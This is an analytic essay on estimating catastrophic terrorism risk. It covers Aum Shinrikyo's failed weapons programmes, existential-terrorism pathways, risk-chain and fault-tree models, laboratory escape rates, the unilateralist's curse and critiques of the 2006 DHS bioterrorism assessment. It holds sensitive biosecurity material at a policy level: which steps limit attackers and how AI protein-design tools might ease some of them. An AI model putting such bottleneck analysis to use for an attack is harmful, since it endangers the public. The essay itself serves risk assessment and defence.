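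Danzig and colleagues found that before the Tokyo subway attack, the cult had used, or tried to use, biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven. They concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed. The cult had made considerable amounts of sarin in a laboratory, though its purpose-built factory never produced any. Asahara's physician, Tomomasa Nakagawa, told them that mass production was only a few years away. He had inside knowledge, but his estimate was a guess because the factory had not yet worked.

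### Why most of Aum's attempts failed

According to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that chemical weapons were easier for the cult because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes skill that people gain only through practice. The virologist who ran the biological work had little experience with bacteria. Both programmes also had trouble spreading their agents effectively.

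The cult's organisation made these difficulties worse. A small group of leaders did most of the work, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma between secrecy and skill. Asahara's authority let the programmes start quickly and get money, but it also put people in charge who could not judge whether the work was any good. Members once travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the difficulties to unchecked fantasy, the limits imposed by the cult's ideology, and a capricious leader.

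Police pressure delayed the cult's biological work even though the police knew very little. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests led the cult to expect a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police had not discovered. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

Analysts disagree about how far these failures apply to other groups. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) argues that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be very demanding if a group so rich, dedicated and highly motivated could not do it. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. He also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several obstacles would probably have been enough to cause it. That favours Rosenau's view, because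 a successor would have to avoid all of Aum's mistakes. But Aum is a single case, which shows that a rich group can fail but is very little evidence of how often such groups would.

Aum's persistence is more worrying. Repeated accidents and years of attacks that hurt nobody did not deter its leaders. Danzig and colleagues therefore regard a group's early failures as a warning that it may succeed if it keeps trying. An analyst in 1993 who judged Aum's capability by its results would have rated it close to harmless, two years before its attack on the Tokyo subway.

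### Did Aum want to kill everyone?

Writers on existential risk often present Aum as the real-life example of an omnicidal group. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence, came to a different view after interviewing members in and out of prison. They expected outside powers to start a nuclear war. They believed the cult would protect them, and that they would then help rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Torres used Aum as an example of a movement advocating something like omnicide, but also quoted Juergensmeyer's account that Aum expected people with "great karma" and those under the cult's protection to survive.

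Juergensmeyer's method deserves some weight. Meggitt's *In Response* praises him for spending much of his career talking to religious terrorists, while others only talk about them. But people who speak after a notorious crime have reasons to play down what they wanted. Rank-and-file members may also have known little. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were making. Interviews with ordinary members can establish what the cult taught them, but not what Asahara had decided.

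His teaching had also changed. In 1985 he said his followers could avert the coming apocalypse. Later he said it was inevitable but only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Juergensmeyer's interviewees described something close to the second view, while accounts that focus on the weapons describe the third.

The leaders' actions are better evidence than either. As they prepared to spray toxin in 1990, Asahara urged every follower who could travel to escape the coming disaster by attending a seminar on Ishigaki, a remote southern island. About 1,000 people came, and many of them became monks or nuns. He may have been trying to save them, recruit them, or both, but neither aim fits with wanting everyone dead. In 1995 the leaders targeted Kasumigaseki, the district of government ministries and the National Police Agency. That fits a common explanation of the attack,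 that Asahara hoped to disrupt a police raid he was expecting.

Aum was willing to kill on an enormous scale but was probably not omnicidal, because it planned for some people to survive. This matters most for estimates of extinction risk, since Aum is the best-known supposed example of a group that tried to kill everyone.

### "Apocalyptic" as a warning sign

The word "apocalyptic" encourages this kind of mistake. Meggitt (2020) objects in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* that scholars often use it as a synonym for "religious", and that they assume a group's beliefs about the end of the world override its other beliefs and govern all its behaviour. In practice a movement may argue over its prophecies, preach them harder when it needs recruits and drop them when they become inconvenient. The Islamic State's emphasis on the end times rose and fell with its fortunes.

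Such a label produces false positives, because many people hold apocalyptic beliefs and almost none of them are violent. Torres cited a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. That is close to 100 million adults. Torres treated the figure as evidence of a large base from which violent movements might grow, but it also means that the belief would be a poor test of violent intent. If 1,000 of those adults were planning violence, a test that flagged everyone who held the belief would be wrong about 99,999 of every 100,000 people it flagged.

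The label can also affect policy. In August 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American military officer, said the Islamic State had an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision" and would eventually have to be defeated. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* argues that this description became part of the case for American military action. Officials who believe that a group wants the world to end are unlikely to look for anything it would bargain over.

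Meggitt thinks there are good grounds for abandoning the idea of apocalyptic terrorism, but he doubts that anyone will, so he asks scholars to define it more narrowly and use it far more cautiously. One way to do so is to separate groups that wait for the end of the world from groups that believe they must bring it about. Aum changed from the first kind to the second around 1990. An observer who knew only that Aum was "apocalyptic" would have missed the change, because Asahara had already been predicting catastrophe for about five years.

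### Three ways a terrorist might endanger humanity

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman, two American terrorism researchers, ask whether any group outside government could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They conclude that several have wanted to, but that "their ambition has historically vastly outweighed their capability". They judge the likelihood of such a catastrophe to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

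Their review of the record was informal. They discuss selected groups, such as Aum and RISE, but do not describe a systematic search of attack databases or a rule for including a case. RISE, a radical environmental group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Aum also planned to have survivors. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that the paper was "largely a thought experiment". Ackerman has studied terrorism for decades, and the finding fits what Danzig's team learned about Aum, but it is an expert judgement and not a count.

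They find the difficulty of acting alone somewhat reassuring. Causing extinction would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group needs members who share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist movements because of a relative or lover, or for excitement, but hardly anyone would help to destroy the world for such reasons. The Aum case weakens this argument somewhat, because its leaders needed a dozen committed people and got the rest of their labour from followers who didn't know what they were working on.

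Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish three pathways. The first is an existential attack, in which terrorists use a catastrophic weapon themselves or trick a state into using its own. They consider an engineered pathogen the only existing weapon that terrorists might even plausibly make and use on their own to cause extinction. In an indirect attack, terrorists might deceive a state's early-warning system during a crisis and set off a nuclear war.

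The second pathway is a spoiler, an attack on a measure that protects humanity from a separate danger. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter article by the same two authors, describes a hypothetical asteroid on course for Earth. The leader of a spiritual group decides that a higher power sent it and drives a truck bomb into the launch site of the rocket that would deflect it. The attack requires no advanced weapon, but repairs would take three weeks and the asteroid arrives the next day.

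In the third, systemic harm, the terrorists may have no wish to endanger humanity. The article's example is a nuclear attack that destroys Manhattan. The United States then turns to revenge and rebuilding and cuts nearly everything else, including its asteroid defences, so nobody is ready when astronomers detect an asteroid a few years later.

| Pathway | What the terrorists need | What else has to happen | Past cases that bear on it |
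|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | A wish for catastrophe and extraordinary technical skill | Defences fail or, for a nuclear war, leaders react as the terrorists hope | Aum and RISE, which both failed |
| Spoiler | Modest skill and usually, though not always, a wish for catastrophe | A separate danger is already close, and no backup is ready in time | None for a spoiler that succeeded |
| Systemic harm | The means for a major conventional or unconventional attack | Governments neglect or worsen another danger, which then arrives | The response to the September 2001 attacks, as a partial parallel |

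The last column contains all the historical evidence, which supports the overall verdict more strongly for direct attacks than for spoilers. Some groups attempted direct attacks but were not skilled enough. For spoilers, nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid that was about to hit the Earth, so no terrorist has had the chance to interfere, and the lack of cases doesn't show whether one could. Kallenborn and Ackerman rely instead on the rarity of such moments, which is a reasonable argument but comes from astronomy rather than the history of terrorism. It would not apply to a measure that had to work every day for decades, which is one reason they recommend backups as well as policing.

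### Torres's forecast, ten years on

In August 2016 Torres predicted that ecoterrorism and apocalyptic terrorism would increase "nontrivially in the coming decades". Torres argued that environmental decline would make activists more desperate, and that droughts, migration and rapid technological change would create social stress in which apocalyptic movements tend to form. Torres also reasoned that if extremists remain a fixed share of religious believers, their number will grow with the number of believers.

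The forecast is hard to test because it gives no number, measure or closing date. It also lists 2039 and 2076, both still in the future, as years when apocalyptic feeling may run high among some Muslims. The argument from population predicts a change too small to detect so far. The world has about a tenth more people than in 2016, so if the share of extremists stayed constant, their number would also have grown by about a tenth. Deaths from terrorism can change by more than that from one year to the next.

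Terrorism has become less deadly overall. In the Global Terrorism Database, an academic record of attacks since 1970, worldwide deaths peaked in 2014 and had fallen by more than half by 2019, the year the Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria. The Global Terrorism Index, which counts differently, put deaths in 2024 at about 7,500 and still ranked the Islamic State and its affiliates as the deadliest organisation. If the Islamic State is apocalyptic, as Torres believed, the largest apocalyptic movement of the period killed far fewer people after the forecast than before it. But there may be very little apocalyptic terrorism to count if Meggitt is right to distrust the label.

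Ecoterrorism raises the same problem. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist. Counting his attack as ecoterrorism would put the death toll since 2016 far above the three people Ted Kaczynski killed before then. But he chose his victims because they were Muslims, and white nationalism explains that choice better than concern for wildlife. The activists Torres had in mind, who want to save nature from humanity, have carried out no comparable attack.

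In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four other people. He had apparently been drawn to "efilism", the belief that life contains so much suffering that creating more of it is wrong. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that no non-state actor had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism, a closely related doctrine, as its platform. That is less reassuring now that someone has apparently used violence for a very similar reason. However, he had only the capability of an ordinary bomber, and his target was a single building.

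The bombing gives little support to the forecast, which concerned environmental and religious violence. It better matches the negative utilitarians on Torres's later lists of dangerous agents, and one attack by one man cannot establish a trend. After ten years, the growth that Torres expected has not clearly appeared, but the forecast covered "coming decades" and could still come true. To make it testable, Torres needed to specify which groups counted, whether to measure attacks or deaths, and how large a rise by what year would confirm it.

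### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

Other forecasters have overestimated the near-term threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attacks, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed. Aum had clearly shown intent, but they gave too little weight to its poor results with most of its weapons.

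A long quiet period is real evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose the chance of a terrorist attack killing a million people had been the same in every year since 1945. Even at 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be

(1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. So the record makes a risk much above 3.7 per cent a year hard to believe, but it can't by itself tell 3 per cent from 0.001 per cent. The difference is enormous. At 3.7 per cent a year, at least one such attack in the next 50 years would be about 85 per cent likely. Analysts who believe the true figure is tiny, as most do, have to get that belief from evidence about intent and capability.

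Past cases are even less informative about extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if terrorists ever killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the case. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived so far, even if it survived only by luck. Researchers can study only failed plots, and a successful one might look quite different.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but new technology can change it. Suppose that one group every ten years makes a serious attempt and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The yearly risk is then 0.01 per cent. If a new technology raised the success rate to one in ten, the risk would rise to 1 per cent a year, but the historical record would at first look the same. On average, a century would pass before the first success, so an analyst who waited for the record to change would learn of the danger too late.

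Biology may be changing in this way. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "deskilling", in which better tools reduce the education and experience that laboratory work requires. The experts they cite disagree about how far it has gone. Some think the threat is overblown because technical obstacles persist, especially for non-state groups, while others think engineered threats are close to certain to arrive.

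An analyst can still learn from old cases by asking why each attempt failed and whether the same obstacle remains. Aum's biologists lacked hands-on skill, which better tools might supply. Such tools might also let a smaller team do the work, making it easier to combine expertise with secrecy. They would help less if a group's leader can't tell a working weapon from a useless one, or if its members dismantle their laboratory whenever the police come near. If new tools have removed every obstacle that stopped a past plot, its failure is no longer a reason to expect the next one to fail.

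## Estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed

Once analysts know which obstacles stopped past plots, they need to estimate how likely a new attempt is to get past all of them. They can't calculate this directly from a record with no successes. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem with reactor disasters, which were too rare for them to estimate the probability from past cases. They broke the disaster into more ordinary events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results, a method known as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Jackson and colleagues trace it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which made the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees.

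### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward. Take a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, with invented figures throughout. In any year it has a 10 per cent chance of a spill. After a spill, there is a 5 per cent chance that a worker catches the virus, and then a 20 per cent chance that nobody notices before the worker goes home. The tree forks at each event, and the probability of following one route to its end is the product of the probabilities along it:

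0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent a year. The same tree gives 0.4 per cent for an infection that the laboratory catches in time.

A fault tree starts from the disaster, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Here the top event is an infected worker going home. It requires an infection *and* a failure to notice it, so the two causes meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The infection could come from a spill *or* a needle injury, so those causes meet at an OR gate. If each causes an infection with a probability of 0.5 per cent a year, independently of the other, the probability of at least one is

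1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Multiplying by the 20 per cent chance that nobody notices gives 0.2 per cent a year. That is twice the first answer, because the event tree began with a spill and left out needles. The fault tree also shows that both routes depend on the laboratory missing the infection, so better health checks would reduce the risk from either.

Both diagrams contain only the failures that analysts thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance, which works well for equipment whose parts engineers understand. An attacker may look for a route that is missing from the diagram, or change plans when one route closes. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism.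 Event trees can still show what a given plan would require.

### The risk chain

To carry out a plan, an attacker has to get through every step in turn. This sequence is a risk chain, and it corresponds to a single route through an event tree. For a group of similar actors,

expected successes = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where k is the number of steps and each p is the probability of completing a step, given that the actor has completed the ones before it.

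The next table applies the formula to an invented case with five equally hard steps. Each actor makes one attempt.

| Actors | Attempts | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000001 |
| Strong | 10 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| Weak, with better technology | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.00032 | 3.2 |

At first the strong actors account for almost all the danger, although weak actors outnumber them a thousand to one. Better technology then makes the weak actors 20 times more likely to succeed at each step, which multiplies their chance of completing all five steps by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. As a group, they become the greater danger well before that, when their chance of success at each step passes about 0.126.

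The strong actors' expected 0.31 successes correspond to a 27 per cent probability of at least one success, and the expected 3.2 to a 96 per cent probability. The formula also leaves out severity, even though one success by a state might kill far more people than several by amateurs.

Small errors in the inputs compound in the same way as the improvement in technology. An analyst who knows only that each of five steps has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 can conclude that the attempt's chance of success is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 32. Reporting a single figure from the middle of that range would hide most of the uncertainty.

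Animal-health researchers account for uncertainty by giving the probability of each step as a range. *Quantitative Assessment of the Risk of Introduction of Brucellosis From Ethiopia* estimates the chance that imported sheep and goats will bring a bacterial disease into Germany. Its model has six probabilities. A computer drew a value for each from its range, combined them and repeated the process 10,000 times to produce a spread of estimates. A further test shows which input contributes most to the uncertainty. An analyst of terrorism can use the same procedure but has much poorer data, and repeating the calculation more times does not improve the data. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which also splits an attack into stages and uses six parameters, draws on case studies, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

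### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

The invented example is a simplified version of a model by Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*. They wanted to know whether the greater biological threat comes from many people with few resources or a few powerful actors. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the steps in their model. An actor starts with an irresponsible, misguided or malicious intention, forms a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, turns the data into something living, tests it and releases it.

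Sandberg and Nelson made two main assumptions. The first is that an actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors nearly always fail, very powerful ones nearly always succeed, and the chance rises steeply in between. The second is that actors' power follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power reduces the number of actors by the same factor, such as ten. They also treated the steps as independent.

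On these assumptions, a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any biological attack or release, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But according to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. In the table, weak actors outnumber powerful ones by a thousand to one, but powerful actors are 50 times as likely to complete each step, and that advantage multiplies with every step. With one step, the weak actors would have 100 expected successes and the powerful ones five. With two steps, the powerful actors would lead by 2.5 to one.

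Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson concluded almost the opposite, that disgruntled students and hobbyists as a class represent the bulk of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson say this could happen if the chain became shorter, but it is not their main result. Anyone who cites the model as evidence about present threats needs to state how many steps remain and how hard they are.

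The steps in an attempt are rarely equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson found that when their difficulty differs, the hardest step is the main limit on an actor. Suppose a weak actor has a 0.9 chance at each of four steps and a 0.001 chance at the fifth. Removing the four easy steps would raise the overall chance of success by only about half, from 0.00066 to 0.001. Raising the chance at the hard step to 0.01 would multiply the overall chance by ten.

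*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a seven-step version of the chain to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. It argues that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, and that easier steps effectively shorten the chain. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the effect depends on whether the hardest step is among the four. Aum's biologists struggled to grow and spread bacteria, so help with design alone might not have saved their programme. Finding out how much an AI model helps at any step requires experiments.

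The model also depends on describing each actor by a single number for power. Aum was rich but badly run, so its score would depend on whether the analyst measured money or competence. Intention is even harder to include, because although a government may be far better than a hobbyist at every technical step, power doesn't obviously make anyone more likely to want a pandemic. An analyst who assumes that the chance of success at every step rises with power should therefore leave intention out of the chain and separately estimate how many actors of each kind would try. If only one powerful government in a thousand would make an attempt, the ranking could change again.

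Finally, the headline result concerns who would be responsible *if* an event occurred. It can help analysts divide their attention between governments and amateurs, but it doesn't measure how likely the event is.

### When one step depends on another

The risk chain formula is exact if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Analysts often use the average chance of success at each step instead, which treats the steps as independent. This can produce a very large error, because a group that is good at one step is usually good at the next.

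Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can greatly underestimate the risk when some groups are much more competent than others. Suppose one group in ten is competent and has a 0.8 chance of completing each of five steps, while the other nine have a 0.02 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.098, and multiplying the five averages gives roughly 1 in 110,000. But a competent group has a 0.8⁵ chance of completing all five steps, or about one in three, so the true chance for a group picked at random is about 1 in 30, more than 3,000 times the estimate. The average for all groups no longer applies after the first step, because about four in five of the groups that complete it are competent.

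Dependence can also make an attack less likely. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's secrecy cut its scientists off from people with the right skills. If successfully hiding a programme makes it less likely to work, multiplying separate estimates of the two overstates the chance of achieving both.

Defences may not fail independently either. If two alarms each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. But if power cuts disable both alarms 0.5 per cent of the time, they will fail together at least 50 times as often.

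Checking for such connections becomes laborious as a model grows. Among n parameters there are

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs, because each parameter can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. Doubling the size of the model therefore more than quadruples the number of connections to consider, even before the analyst looks for effects that need three parameters at once. With ten parameters there are 120 possible groups of three. A more detailed model may look more careful while relying on many more unexamined assumptions of independence.

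A Bayesian network reduces the work. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects, and the analyst supplies probabilities only for those links. In the case above, "competence" could be a variable with arrows to all five steps, which would account for most of the connection between them. Jackson and colleagues favour such networks because they make causes explicit and let analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives. They add that large networks are hard to compute and that reliable numbers are hard to get from experts. Leaving out an arrow also assumes that no direct link exists, but a critic can see that assumption on the diagram.

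### Accidents and the number of laboratories

A laboratory that already holds a dangerous virus has lawfully completed most of the steps that defeat an attacker. It has the organism, the equipment and trained staff, and a release needs only a failure of containment. The chain is short, so the number of laboratories matters a great deal:

expected escapes per year = number of laboratories × yearly chance of an escape at each

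If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape each year, the invented figure from the fault tree, 50 laboratories would together have an average of one escape a decade, and 500 would have one a year. Most escapes might infect nobody else, so the analyst multiplies the expected number of escapes by the chance that an escape starts an outbreak. Doubling the number of laboratories doubles the expected escapes only if the new ones are as careful as the old. New laboratories might have less experienced staff if the expansion is rapid, but they might also have better equipment.

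The yearly rate has to come from past accidents. According to the online science magazine Undark, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby started their assessment from past accidents, as did Lynn Klotz, a critic of risky virus research. Klotz obtained nearly 200 incident reports from the US National Institutes of Health through a freedom of information request. His analysis did not go through peer review, but reports of real accidents are still much firmer evidence than anyone has for the steps of a terrorist plot.

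Records of high-security laboratories and their accidents are still incomplete. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of security risks in biology, cites an expert who told a reporter that no official international database of laboratories at the highest biosafety level exists, and that governments need not acknowledge having such a laboratory. A consulting company told the same reporter that accidents at these sites happen but go unreported. If laboratories report only half their escapes, the true rate is double the recorded one. Both numbers in the formula, the count of laboratories and the rate of escapes, are therefore uncertain, and secrecy tends to make both estimates too low.

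The comparison between accidents and deliberate attacks depends on severity, since accidents could cause most small outbreaks even if attacks account for most of the risk of extinction. Torres thought that far more agents might cause an existential disaster by accident than would try to cause one. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes deliberate misuse as much more likely than a well-intentioned accident to kill a substantial fraction of humanity. Its comparison leaves out AI systems that act as attackers, which it treats as a separate category that might outweigh the others. The post's view is plausible because most researchers have no reason to create anything that could do so much harm, whereas an attacker might try to. But it is one person's judgement, and Torres's claim was about the number of agents rather than the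 chance that each would succeed.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster by doing something they wrongly believe is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed a group of people who each care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They showed that if all of them act on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

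Suppose that the step would in fact be harmful, and that each person has a probability p of misjudging it and going ahead. The probability that one person holds back is 1 − p. If the judgements are independent, the probability that all n people hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The group is therefore more likely than not to do the harmful thing, because one overconfident member is enough, even if the other 99 are cautious.

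Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winning bidder valued the item most highly, and so may well have overestimated its worth. Similarly, whoever acts first on a risky plan is probably the person most optimistic about it. Someone who notices that many equally well-informed people could have acted but chose not to has reason to doubt their own judgement.

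As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They consider several ways to apply it, none of which requires the members to end up agreeing: the group can share its evidence and discuss the decision, each member can give more weight to the fact that others have held back, or everyone can defer to a vote or an authority.

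A hypothetical example shows what a voting rule would change. Five governments could each try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Each has a 90 per cent chance of judging the plan correctly, whether it is harmful or beneficial, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
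| Any government may act alone | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote removes nearly all of the danger with very little downside. Giving every government a veto creates the curse in reverse, because a single mistaken objection can block a plan that would have helped everyone.

The vote works so well because each government is usually right and their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty climate model, they would tend to be wrong together. The curse would then be weaker, because the five governments would behave more like one, but voting would also offer little protection.

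The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that unilateral action has usually benefited society, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Many reformers and inventors went ahead when most of their contemporaries thought they were wrong. In the example above, suppose that a plan is beneficial but that a common prejudice leaves each government only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. Even if their judgements are otherwise independent, a majority would approve the plan only 16 per cent of the time, but at least one government would act alone 83 per cent of the time.

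This is a strong argument against applying the principle to every new idea. It is weaker for decisions that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because a society can recover from most failed inventions but can't learn from an experiment that kills everyone. The historical record also includes successful mavericks but no human extinctions to weigh against them.

The principle also raises practical difficulties. Someone exposing a government cover-up has to act unilaterally, because asking the government's permission would defeat the purpose. Consultation takes time, and on a sensitive subject it spreads knowledge that the group may want to contain. Analysts face the same problem when they decide what to publish. The group may also be hard to define. If only a few enthusiastic specialists can take a risky step but everyone else would suffer from it, a vote among the specialists could approve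 a plan that the rest of the world would reject. Finally, the principle restrains only people who are willing to follow it, so it would mainly reduce mistakes by conscientious people and would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

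## Modelling an adversary who adapts

A risk chain describes one plan against one set of defences, but an adversary who is watching can change the plan when the defences change.

Suppose a government has two sites to protect and one guard force. All the figures here are invented. The loss from a successful attack would be 100 at site A and 60 at site B, in whatever unit the government uses for harm. An attack on an unguarded site succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If all the guards go to A, an attack there succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while an attack on B still succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the guards divide between the sites, an attack on either succeeds 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected loss from one attack.

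| Defence | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard only A | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| Split the guards | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 0.25 × 60 = 15 |

If 70 per cent of past attacks were on sites like A and 30 per cent on sites like B, an analyst who treats those frequencies as fixed would recommend guarding only A. That gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16, while splitting the guards gives 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 22.

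An attacker who can see the guards and wants to do as much damage as possible would then attack B, causing an expected loss of 30. If the guards had split up, the same attacker would have chosen A, causing an expected loss of 25, so splitting the guards is the better choice against this attacker. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, writes that the probability of an attack has to be conditional on the defender's actions.

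Assuming a fixed probability of attack can also make a defence look worse than it is, because it leaves out deterrence. Wang and Neil (2021), in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples*, describe an organisation deciding whether to protect some data. Protection costs it 100 and a successful attack costs it 200. The attacker pays 100 to attack and gains 200 if the attack succeeds, which has a probability of 0.8 without protection and 0.2 with it. The attacker can therefore expect to gain 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 by attacking unprotected data and to lose 60 by attacking protected data, so protection deters the attack. The organisation loses 100 if it pays for protection and an expected 160 if it doesn't. If its analyst had assumed a fixed 50 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss would have seemed to be 120 with protection and 80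 without it.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem on a much larger scale. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. The department hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first assessment in 2006.

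The assessment ranked 28 pathogens and toxins. For each one, the analysts built an event tree with 17 stages, which included the terrorists' decisions and the authorities' chances to stop them. Experts estimated thousands of probabilities for the outcomes at each tree's stages. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges, solved the tree for each set and combined the results with estimates of how many people would die. The analysts then rescaled the results so that the 28 average risks added up to one.

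A National Research Council committee reviewed this work at the department's request in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). Its main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve. DHS had asked experts to supply the probability of each decision at the start. The committee thought DHS should instead derive these probabilities from an analysis of what the terrorists want and can do.

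The National Academies' chapter on methods, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, illustrates the difference. If scientists discovered that one of the pathogens was far more effective than they had thought, the estimated death toll in the department's tree would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that pathogen would stay the same. That probability also would not change if the United States built up a defence that terrorists could observe.

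The committee also found that the rescaling hid the size of the risk. If better alarms and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every pathogen by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. A ranking of this kind can help officials divide a fixed budget, but it can't show whether the budget is too small.

The analysts also used the wrong formula for the average number of attacks that a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it, given that the first had succeeded. If each further attack has a 0.9 chance of getting through, the correct average is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement formula in later briefing papers gave 91. The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

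Five committee members also made their case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), which applies the department's method to the attacks of September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

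This example is less convincing than the committee's main argument. Any fully specified attack is improbable in advance, because an attacker has so many alternatives, and an event tree allows for this by adding up the risks of all the possible attacks. Small probabilities are not a problem if they are correct, but experts have no good way to estimate them without working out which plan would look best to al-Qaeda.

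### What the reviewers proposed, and the department's reply

The committee suggested three alternatives. The simplest kept most of the existing tree but treated the terrorists' actions as decisions instead of random events, so that they always pick the option with the greatest expected damage. The second had three stages: the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government limits the damage with the defences it has already bought. The third was a game-theoretic model with random variation in the outcomes. The National Academies also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. It can reveal weaknesses analysts have overlooked, but it doesn't directly show which defence is the best use of money.

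Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, developed a version of the three-stage model that adds uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. They use it to estimate both the present risk and how much each investment would reduce it. Their demonstration, a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, shows that the calculation is possible but not that its predictions are right.

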